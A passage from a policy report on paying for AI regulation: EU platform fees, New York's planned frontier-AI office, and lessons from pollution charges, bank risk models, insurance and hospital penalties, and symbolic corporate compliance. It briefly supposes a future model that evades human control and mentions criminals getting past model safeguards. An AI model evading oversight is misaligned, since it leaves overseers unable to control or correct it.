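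The largest payers still challenged the fee in court, although the sums were small for them. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). They disputed how the Commission had counted users. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) records that the Commission relied mainly on estimates from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and described its method in an annex to each fee decision.

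On 10 September 2025, the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The judges held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a more formal type of EU rule. They found no error in the duty to pay. The annulled decisions would stay in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct its procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). The court also accepted that the Commission may use one common method for all companies (European Audiovisual Observatory).

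That did not end the litigation. Europe.pub reported that Meta, TikTok and Google had together brought five cases over the fees. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, August 2026) found that challenges were still pending and that smaller services did not know whether they would cross the threshold of 45 million users. A fee based on compute would invite the same disputes, though a legislature could avoid some of them by putting the counting method into the law from the start.

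Companies have nevertheless paid the fees. The European Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for supervision in 2025. The work cost €42.56 million, about €15.6 million less, partly because the Commission recruited staff later than planned, so it had money for experts before it had hired them. It counted the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff for 24 services. During the year it sent more than 80 requests for information, issued seven preliminary findings that companies had broken the law, and imposed its first fine. It was therefore willing to act against companies that paid for its staff, but the record does not show whether the platforms became safer as a result.

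### New York's AI office

New York will soon charge AI developers in a similar way. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statements will go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must renew them every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

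The statute requires the department to charge developers "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law, but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The department could divide the bill equally, by revenue or by compute. If the office cost $50 million, the small developer in the earlier example would owe $10 million, $125,000 or $2.4 million respectively. The law also sets no ceiling, whereas the EU's is 0.05 per cent. The amended Act gives the department broad powers to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, so it can probably settle the question by regulation.

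The requirement is a registration, not a licence in the sense of the deterrence example. A developer has to state its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and no provision lets the office reject a complete statement because the developer's models are dangerous. The office also can't cancel the registration of a developer that breaks its own safety framework. That developer would face the fines of up to $1 million and $3 million, but could keep operating.

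The penalty for not registering is smaller still, at $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessment. A developer that went a year without registering would owe $365,000 on top of its assessment. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state may take enforcement action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. Most large developers will probably register anyway, because it costs little and openly refusing would embarrass them in front of customers and investors.

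The charge can therefore affect safety mainly through the staff it funds, who will review incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT examine developers' safety frameworks. Because the centre has other funding, some of the work will not depend on what developers pay.

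Because only a handful of companies pay, each may cover a fifth or more of the office's budget. None can lawfully withhold its share to influence an investigation, and the charge does not expire every five years as the drug fees do, so DIGIT has less reason than the FDA to make promises in return. The companies could still press the legislature to keep the office small, or support a federal law that takes over its work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Developers would then pay a federal fee that covered only a register, and the federal officials who replaced New York's would depend on Congress for most of their budget.

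## What did similar incentives achieve in other regulated sectors?

Incentives like those proposed for AI have reduced harm in sectors where officials could measure the harm often and check the measurements. After Sweden began charging power plants and factories for nitrogen oxide emissions, they halved their emissions per unit of energy within 15 years. French manufacturers emitted less carbon dioxide because of the EU's carbon market. Where regulated companies supplied the figures themselves, reported harm sometimes fell more than actual harm. German banks that could use their own risk models to set their capital requirements, for example, reported too little risk. Insurance premiums based on a company's accident record and penalties for hospitals whose patients are readmitted had mixed results, and researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement was real.

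### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns, and they damage lungs and acidify lakes. Since 1992 Sweden has charged large combustion plants for every kilogram they emit and returned the money to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce. The charge was 40 kronor per kilogram at first and has been 50 since 2008. At the end of the year a plant receives the following amount, or pays it if the result is negative:

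(energy × refund per megawatt-hour) − (kilograms emitted × 50 kronor)

Suppose the scheme covered only two plants, which produce the same amount of energy.

| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (megawatt-hours) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Nitrogen oxides (kilograms) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Charge (kronor) | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Refund (kronor) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
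| Net result (kronor) | +500,000 | −500,000 | 0 |

The cleaner plant gains half a million kronor, although the two plants together pay nothing on net. The real scheme works the same way with more plants. The refund for 2024 was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual report on the charge by Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish environmental agency. At that rate, the cleaner plant would have gained 361,000 kronor and the dirtier one would have paid 639,000, because the average Swedish plant was cleaner than the average of these two. Of the 415 production units in the scheme, 113 gained money and 302 paid. The agency kept about 11 million of the 573 million kronor in charges to cover its costs.

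Plants measure their emissions continuously with their own instruments, which an outside party has to calibrate every year. A plant with a gap in its measurements usually pays for at least one and a half times its normal emissions during the gap, as Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009) explain in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*. In 2024 the agency found that 19 plants had not met all the measurement rules, mostly because they had neglected monthly checks. The unit with the highest emissions per unit of energy that year had used the default figure all year.

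Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner compared plants before and after the charge and drew on a survey of 114 of them. The share of plants in the scheme that reported having equipment or methods to reduce nitrogen oxides rose from 7 per cent in 1992 to 62 per cent in 1993. Average emissions fell from 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour in 1992 to 205 in 2007. Total emissions stayed at around 15,000 tonnes a year, because more plants joined the scheme and the energy they produced rose by 77 per cent.

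This design has no control group, and the plants also had to obey emission limits Sweden introduced in 1988. Survey respondents said their plants would not have taken 47 per cent of their 162 measures without the charge. The plants took another 22 per cent mainly to meet the limits, and the rest for other reasons, such as saving money. But the limits can't explain the whole fall, since 73 plants the agency examined separately emitted on average 40 per cent less than their limits allowed. Naturvårdsverket also notes that emissions from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by only about 18 per cent.

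About a third of the early reductions cost the plants little or nothing. The scheme required operators to measure nitrogen oxides continuously, so they could use the readings to adjust the air supply or temperature. The measurement requirement may therefore have caused some of the reductions attributed to the charge. Progress later slowed, and in 2024 emissions per unit of energy were about 57 per cent below their starting level but slightly higher than in the late 2010s.

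France introduced a charge on the same gases in 1990, at about 1 per cent of the Swedish level and without continuous measurement. The charge had no measurable effect on emissions. Sweden could set a high charge partly because the refund weakened the industry's opposition.

Researchers have found little outright cheating in the Swedish scheme, but methods that reduce nitrogen oxides often increase other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report an estimate that the damage from these increases made up 23 per cent of the scheme's total cost. The refund also gives plants a reason not to share their methods for cutting emissions. If the cleaner plant teaches the dirtier one how to cut its emissions to 10,000 kilograms, each plant's refund only equals its charge, and the cleaner plant loses half a million kronor. An AI developer in a similar scheme would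 lose money by publishing a safety method that its rivals could use.

### The European carbon market

The EU has put a price on carbon dioxide since 2005 by capping total emissions from more than 12,000 power stations and factories. A company has to hand over one allowance for each tonne it emits, and it can buy or sell allowances. Manufacturers received most of theirs free in the early years, but they could still profit from emitting less by selling the ones they saved.

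EU governments gave out slightly too many emissions allowances. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) calculated in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 per cent below the number of allowances. When the surplus became known in April 2006, the price halved from around €30. Companies could not keep the first allowances for use after 2007, so by the end of that year even this small surplus had made them nearly worthless. Later allowances could be saved, but a recession reduced demand for them, and the European Commission put the surplus in 2013 at about 2.1 billion, enough to cover more than a year's emissions.

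The most careful evidence on the EU carbon market's early effect comes from France. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) calculated French manufacturers' emissions from official fuel-use records that predate the market. They matched companies in the market with similar companies outside it and compared how the two groups changed. The market reduced participating companies' emissions by 14 per cent in the first phase (2005 to 2007) and 16 per cent in the second (2008 to 2012), with no detectable loss of output or jobs.

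Companies cut emissions in a period when the allowance price fell to zero, and Colmer and colleagues found that they did so mainly by investing in cleaner equipment, which lasts for many years. Throughout 2006 and 2007, contracts for second-phase allowances still cost at least €15, so a company choosing a new furnace had reason to expect a real price later. This probably explains why the price collapse did less damage than one would expect. It also suggests that an incentive can keep working through a bad year if companies believe it will last.

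Researchers found lower emissions from manufacturers in Norway under the EU Emissions Trading System, but no reduction in Germany or Lithuania. Christoph, who modelled his proposal for compute permits on this system, writes that emissions under it have fallen by roughly 47 per cent since 2005. The recession, the changing mix of European industry and other policies also contributed to that decline, so the figure does not measure the effect of the carbon price alone.

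Companies could have appeared to cut emissions by moving dirty production elsewhere. Colmer and colleagues checked for this and found no increase in imported inputs or purchased electricity. The worst abuse was tax fraud in the trading of allowances. Criminals bought allowances free of value-added tax in one country, sold them with the tax added in another, and disappeared without handing over the tax. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2009 that this had cost taxpayers about €5 billion.

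Free allowances can also reward companies for polluting more before a scheme starts. Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering, in which each company's allowance is its emissions in a base year multiplied by a factor below one. A company cannot change its allowance if the base year is already over, but if the base year is next year and the factor is 0.9, every extra tonne it emits that year earns it 0.9 allowances in each later year. To avoid this, a government that handed out compute permits the same way would have to choose a base year that ended before developers learned of the plan.

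### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive for a bank, so a requirement to hold more of it against risky loans works like a charge on risk. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, the basic formula is:

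capital = 8 per cent × risk weight × size of the loan

Before the reform, the risk weight depended on broad categories. An ordinary company loan of €100 million had a weight of 100 per cent and required €8 million of capital, however sound the company was. The reform let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower probability meant a lower weight. Supervisors had to approve every model first, and many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

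*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on the gradual approval of banks' risk models by supervisors. The same company might owe money to two large banks, one that already used its own estimates to set its capital and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default in the same year, but only the first could hold less capital if its estimate was low.

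The banks that could save capital gave estimates of default probability that were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced the capital they had to hold by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent at a typical level of risk. Losses on these loans were similar to or higher than losses on the other loans, so the loans were no safer. Interest rates on them were also at least as high, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Using actual default rates instead of the reported probabilities would have raised the capital required for all loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

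Under-reporting was worst where it saved the most capital, such as at banks with little to spare, and it was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Estimates for existing loans stayed about the same when those loans moved to the new system, but the errors were larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues therefore think the reform changed how banks used and maintained their models, though they acknowledge other possible explanations. This is worse for a regulator than crude falsification, because the regulator could check each model, approve it in good faith, and still get the wrong total.

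The reform steered lending towards borrowers who looked safe, as intended, but the banks understated these borrowers' risk the most. The large banks expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the smaller banks, which could not afford the models. Risk-weighted compute permits would face a similar problem if evaluators relied on developers' own models and test results. A developer with hundreds of safety staff could also produce a more persuasive file than an equally risky small one.

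### Accident records and insurance premiums

In most American states, employers must buy insurance that pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages. For all but the smallest employers, the premium depends on the company's own record as well as its industry. Insurers call this experience rating, and a simplified version of the formula is:

premium = industry rate × payroll × modifier

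modifier = 1 + credibility × (actual losses ÷ expected losses − 1)

The losses usually cover three years. Credibility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company's record reflects its safety rather than luck. It is close to 0 for a small company and much higher for a very large one. Suppose the industry rate and payroll give a premium of $1 million, the company's expected losses over three years are $1.8 million, and its credibility is 0.5. If its actual losses are $2.7 million, its modifier is 1.25 and it pays $1.25 million. Preventing one $180,000 accident would save it $50,000 a year for three years.

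Insurers count claims, which can fall even when injuries don't, and this is the source of the dispute. Suppose a factory has 50 injuries a year and workers file claims for 40 of them. If claims fall to 32, injuries may have fallen to 40, or there may still have been 50, with more workers talked out of claiming. The premium falls by the same amount either way. An employer can also bring an injured worker back on light duties before wage payments begin, so that the claim consists of medical bills alone. In most states the formula counts only 30 per cent of such a claim. An early return can help the worker recover, but it can also hide a serious injury.

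Deaths offer a better test because they are much harder to hide. Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, found that death rates fell significantly in forestry and construction after the Canadian province of Ontario introduced experience rating in both industries in 1984. In the United States, Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, compared workers in states with different benefits and estimated that death rates at work would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. That estimate covers the whole insurance system, including the part that does not depend on a company's record.

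Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) surveyed firms in Quebec for *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* and found that experience-rated firms made more effort to prevent accidents but also fought claims more aggressively. A systematic review by Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. But Harry Arthurs, a law professor who reviewed Ontario's system for its insurance board in 2012, concluded that some employers had almost certainly been suppressing claims and that the board had not done enough about it.

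Experience rating probably prevents some accidents, but the fall in claims overstates how many. The deaths are the strongest evidence because employers had little control over whether they were counted. The equivalent for AI would be harm that victims or outsiders report, since a developer can much more easily conceal an incident on its own computers.

### Hospital readmissions

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has since October 2012 reduced payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. It counts patients who enter any hospital again within 30 days of discharge, initially after treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. It then calculates:

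excess readmission ratio = the hospital's readmissions ÷ those expected for similar patients

A hospital may lose up to 3 per cent of its basic Medicare payments for inpatients (1 per cent in the first year) if the ratio of patients who return to the number expected to return is above 1. Medicare estimates the expected number from the ages and illnesses on the hospital's bills. If 40 patients return and Medicare expected 36, the ratio is 1.11. If the hospital records more illnesses for the same patients, Medicare might expect 40, and the ratio falls to 1 without any change in care. The actual calculation also adjusts for chance in small hospitals.

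*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,387 hospitals. Readmissions fell from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015 for conditions in the programme, and from 15.3 to 13.1 per cent for other conditions. Hospitals also kept more returning patients under observation without admitting them, which does not count as a readmission. But readmissions did not fall most at the hospitals where observation grew fastest, so observation was probably not the main reason for the decline.

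Patient coding mattered more. A change in billing software standards at about the time the programme began let hospitals list more diagnoses on each bill, which made patients look sicker. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that correcting for this change removed 48 per cent of the apparent improvement in risk-adjusted readmissions. Much of this was due to coincidental timing, so it would be unfair to call it all gaming. After a further correction for different starting levels, readmissions fell no more under the programme than in the comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

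Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, was more positive. He compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalty with those that had less, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' response to the penalty. About half of the decrease came from better care, and the rest from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

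Turning away a returning patient can be dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether the programme caused deaths. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the programme's announcement among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. For heart failure, the extra rise was about a quarter of a percentage point. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) examined the same three conditions and found no change in trend that they could attribute to the programme, since deaths after discharge for heart failure had already been increasing for years. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, also found no evidence of additional deaths, and Gupta found fewer deaths from heart attacks. It remains unproven that the penalties killed patients, even after several research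 teams studied millions of patient records.

### Measuring harm

The Swedish charge and the carbon market are the clearest successes. In both, the payment depends on how much of the pollutant is emitted, and someone other than the payer checks the figure. Independent measurement is not strictly necessary, since Swedish plants read their own meters. But they can't adjust the meters freely, and they pay more for a missing reading than for a high one. The banks' figure, by contrast, was a prediction that only the banks fully understood.

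Officials can count compute and check developers' figures against chip sales and cloud bills, so it seems to meet this condition. But Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm". In the Swedish formula, compute corresponds to the energy that determines the refund, and AI has no equivalent of the kilograms of nitrogen oxides that determine the charge. If the charge and the refund were both proportional to compute, every developer would get back exactly what it paid. The scheme therefore needs a separate measure of harm, and there is no agreed unit of safety.

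Incident reports, which California already requires and New York soon will, are one possible basis for a charge. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) counted 233 publicly reported AI incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. These incidents range from fake videos to fatal accidents, and the count depends on what journalists notice, so it is not yet suitable for setting a charge.

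Suppose two developers with equal numbers of users pay $1 million for each incident they report, and the state divides the money equally between them. One reports 20 incidents and the other 60, so each gets back $40 million. The safer developer gains $20 million and the other loses $20 million. If the less safe developer hides 40 of its incidents, neither gains or loses anything. ItSaves $20 million that its honest rival would otherwise have received. The scheme would need something like the Swedish penalty for missing readings, charging developers several times more for an incident that outsiders discover than for one they report themselves.

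### Rare disasters

Swedish boilers emit nitrogen oxides whenever they run, and about one in five Medicare patients in the programme's original groups used to be readmitted within a month. Both the plant or hospital and the authority that pays it can therefore see any improvement within a year. No developer has yet caused an AI catastrophe of the kind that worries regulators most, so there is no record on which to base a premium.

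Waiting for developers to build up a safety record would not help much. Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 2 per cent chance. There is a 74 per cent chance that both will have a clean record after ten years, and an insurer would give such a record almost no weight. Even for workplace accidents, American insurance formulas count only part of a very large loss, because one large accident is weaker evidence about a company than many small ones.

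Regulators could use small incidents to estimate a developer's risk of disaster, assuming that developers with more of them are also more likely to cause one. The oil company BP relied on similar reasoning before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce the number of rude or false answers every month without learning anything about whether its next model would evade human control.

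Small incidents are more informative about large ones when both have the same cause. If criminals regularly get past a model's safeguards to write fraud messages, the same weakness might help someone with a much worse plan. A charge that led the developer to fix the weakness would reduce both risks, but it would do less about failures that first appear in a more capable model.

### Knowing what to do, and having a reason to do it

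More than half of the Swedish plants could adopt a remedy within a year because suppliers already sold the equipment and operators knew how to tune boilers. French manufacturers could buy more efficient machines. Hospitals had fewer remedies that were sure to work, but they could call patients after discharge or check their medicines.

AI developers know how to do some comparable things, such as protecting model files from theft, blocking known criminals' accounts and paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. An incentive could lead them to do more of this fairly quickly. But they would first have to discover a method for keeping control of systems more capable than their testers, and the fast response in Sweden is weak evidence about how quickly a payment produces discoveries.

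The payment also has to be large relative to the cost of the remedy. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that in the first five years of the Swedish scheme, reducing emissions cost plants an estimated 12 to 25 kronor per kilogram, compared with a charge of 40 kronor. Once the price of a carbon allowance was close to zero, using one cost a company almost nothing. A $10 million fee on an AI developer that gains $500 million by skipping tests would be closer to the French charge on nitrogen oxides than to the Swedish one.

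A refund might make a large charge politically possible for AI too, because developers as a group would get their money back. But it would work less well with so few of them. When a plant cuts its emissions by a kilogram, it saves the charge but also shrinks the fund from which it gets its refund, so it really saves:

charge × (1 − the plant's share of total energy)

In the example with two equal plants, each keeps only 25 of the 50 kronor. In the real scheme, no owner's share of the energy produced had exceeded 12 per cent by 2007, so every owner kept at least 88 per cent of the incentive. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006) therefore conclude in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* that a refunded charge works much like a tax "as long as there are many producers". Under a similar scheme, an AI developer with 40 per cent of the market would keep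 60 per cent of the incentive, but the state could make up for this by raising the charge.

Collusion would be harder to correct. If all the plants in a refund scheme make the same improvement together, none of them gains on the others, and each gets back what it pays. They would all do better by agreeing not to make the improvement. Hundreds of Swedish plants could hardly have kept such an agreement, but five AI developers might keep one without even discussing it. Bornstein and Bedi already describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly. A tax without refunds does not have this weakness.

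With so few developers, a government would also struggle to tell whether its incentive had worked. Colmer and colleagues could compare regulated manufacturers with similar unregulated ones, and Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower. If a charge covers all five leading AI developers, the others are too different to serve as a control group. A government could phase the charge in, starting with some developers, as happened with the banks' models, but those charged first would complain, and the rest might gain a lead in the meantime.

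### Are imperfect prices better than none?

Christoph replies to such objections that imperfect pricing still does better than no pricing, citing carbon markets and financial regulation. He has a good case on carbon. The early market had too many allowances, a price collapse and serious fraud, but French manufacturers still cut their emissions. Waiting for a perfect design would have delayed those cuts.

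Behn and colleagues compared two ways of setting bank capital requirements but did not study banks without any, so their study can't show what such requirements achieve compared with having none. Their result suggests that a simple requirement can work better than a refined one if the refinement depends on figures that the regulated firm can influence. They cite an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that simple rules can be best when enforcement is weak. They do not settle whether the extra lending made up for the weaker protection. For AI, this is a reason to be wary of large fee discounts based on a developer's own risk estimates, at least until outsiders can check them.

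Whether an imperfect price helps also depends on what is wrong with it. A charge on nitrogen oxides set at half the ideal level still gives every plant a reason to cut emissions, but a charge on all compute may push developers in the wrong direction, as it sometimes does in the race model. Starting with a low rate limits the harm from such a charge but does not make it useful.

The argument is stronger for frequent harms that outsiders can count. A regulator could have independent testers make thousands of new attempts each month to get every large model to produce, for example, working fraud software, and charge developers according to how many attempts succeed. The measure would be imperfect because the test attacks would differ from real ones, but a developer that lowered its score by fixing the underlying weakness would make its customers and the public somewhat safer. No comparable count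 exists for rare catastrophes, so a fee would have to be based on someone's estimate of the risk.

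## When do incentives produce only the appearance of safety?

When a regulator cannot measure the harm it wants to reduce, it usually rewards something it can see, such as a safety team, a written policy or a test report. A developer can supply all of these without changing how it builds or releases its models. The developer gains from this if it saves more money by not running a real safety programme than it expects to lose from being caught.

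### The price of a paper programme

Suppose a regulator cuts a developer's annual fee by $20 million if the developer has a programme for testing models before release. A real programme needs engineers, computing time and the authority to delay a release, and costs $15 million a year. A paper programme is a small office whose reports nobody acts on, and costs $2 million.

| $ million a year | No programme | Real programme | Paper programme |
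|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Gain before any penalty | 0 | 5 | 18 |

The paper programme leaves the developer $13 million better off than the real one, so the real one pays better only if the expected penalty for pretending exceeds $13 million. If the regulator discovers one paper programme in ten, discovery has to cost the developer more than $130 million. If the developer only has to repay the $20 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 65 per cent.

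A bigger discount does not reduce the $13 million advantage of a paper programme over a real one. With a $40 million discount, the developer gains $25 million from a real programme and $38 million from a paper one. With a $10 million discount, a real programme loses the developer $5 million, so if a penalty deters it from pretending, it will run no programme at all.

The comparison changes if the real programme also protects the developer. Suppose it prevents lawsuits and lost sales worth $14 million a year. The developer is then $1 million better off with the real programme than with a paper one, even if nobody checks. Paper programmes are most tempting when the harm falls on outsiders, which is also when a government has most reason to offer an incentive.

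### Formal structure and daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations often adopt formal structures, meaning offices, positions, policies and programmes, because the public, the professions and the state expect them. Most theorists at the time assumed that organisations built these structures to coordinate complicated work. The paper distinguishes the structures from the work staff do each day. A company with a safety department looks responsible, finds it easier to raise money and has an answer to a charge of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

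Such structures can interfere with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, different outsiders make conflicting demands, and close inspection would only document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to let their work diverge from their formal structure, which they called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals without looking too closely, keep goals vague, and avoid collecting data on results. In one of their examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. None of this requires anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders assume in good faith that the structure does its job and tactfully overlook signs that it doesn't.

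Decoupling should be harder where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but Meyer and Rowan pointed out that nobody can discredit a high-school graduate so easily. An AI model's safety is hard to judge, like the graduate's education, because testers can't try every situation. Their article offers propositions and illustrations rather than measurements, so it gives a reason to expect decoupled safety offices but doesn't show how common they are.

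### When courts accept the structure as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how the law can encourage decoupling. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but never clearly defined it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law*. Many created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures.

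In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman asked why more and more employers gave non-union staff due-process protections, such as formal grievance procedures, that neither the government nor a union had demanded. She concluded that the legal environment as a whole changes how employers govern their staff, beyond what any single statute requires. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace the spread of anti-discrimination offices and rules.

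The courts then began to treat these structures as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment-discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, most often when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that they could not observe. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. This correlation can't entirely rule out the possibility that employers with good procedures also had better cases. Both studies used the same data set, so they do not independently confirm each other.

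In 1998 the Supreme Court wrote a version of this deference into sexual harassment law. Employers could defend themselves against some claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. A company's own complaints procedure thus became part of the legal test. Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for the general process in which companies respond to a vague law by creating their own structures, and judges come to interpret the law through those structures. Her book *Working Law* (2016) traces this process from the workplace into the courts.

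The same conditions exist in AI law. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can easily read its published safety framework and audit certificate, but cannot observe whether its engineers felt free to object to a release. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits would require courts to defer to the certificate, so the proposal's effect on safety would depend almost entirely on how hard the certificate was to get.

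### Telling symbolic compliance from other failures

A developer can fall short of a safety promise in other ways too, and they call for different responses.

| | Does the programme exist? | Does it affect decisions? | Is the developer open about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compliance | Yes | Hardly | It may say nothing false, but it misleads |
| Evasion | No, or only in false records | No | No |
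| Honest failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openly withdrawn promise | No longer | No | Yes |

In a clear case of evasion, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. An honest failure occurs when testers with enough time and authority miss a weakness that nobody in the field knew about. Google openly withdrew a promise in February 2025, when it published new AI principles without its earlier list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Critics could see the change and object to it.

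Meyer and Rowan also considered open responses, in which an organisation resists outsiders' demands, admits that its structure does not fit its work, or promises to reform. Each response loses the organisation some legitimacy or support, so they expected organisations to find decoupling more attractive.

An accident alone does not show which kind of failure caused it. If a model helps a criminal break into a bank, an inspector needs to know what the testers reported before the release, who read it and what changed. Three ignored warnings suggest that the safety programme existed only on paper. If the testers looked in the right place with the best methods available and found nothing, it was probably an honest failure. The categories also have no sharp boundaries. A real safety team can lose a few people at every budget round until it can only produce reports. Relabelling other compute as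 safety compute is symbolic compliance if the new label is arguable, but evasion if the records are false.

### Companies that promised to police themselves

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and relations with their neighbours. In the programme's early years, the association required no outside checks and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

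*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that joining the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants.

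But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion can close a company's own plant for months, while the neighbours bear most of the damage from routine emissions. This may be why the programme worked for accidents and not for pollution. The accident result would then match the example in which a developer runs a real programme to protect itself.

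In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They followed American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to keep their word.

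Self-policing can still be useful despite these results. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that plants that reported their own violations went on to improve, and that regulators inspected them less. The improvement suggests that these plants deserved the lighter treatment. But they operated under a law that regulators enforced, whereas the early members of Responsible Care risked little by ignoring its codes.

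Privacy offices are a closer precedent for AI, because many of the same companies run them. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed scores of technology workers and read internal documents. As *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises his account, companies produced extensive documentation but limited the privacy staff's contact with product design teams, and stressed procedures over results. Waldman concluded that even committed privacy staff ended up serving the companies' interest in collecting data. His evidence shows in detail how this happens, but it cannot establish what share of privacy offices work this way.

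A penalty can also change what people think they are allowed to do. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late to collect a child. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres and did not rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, lateness stayed at the higher level.

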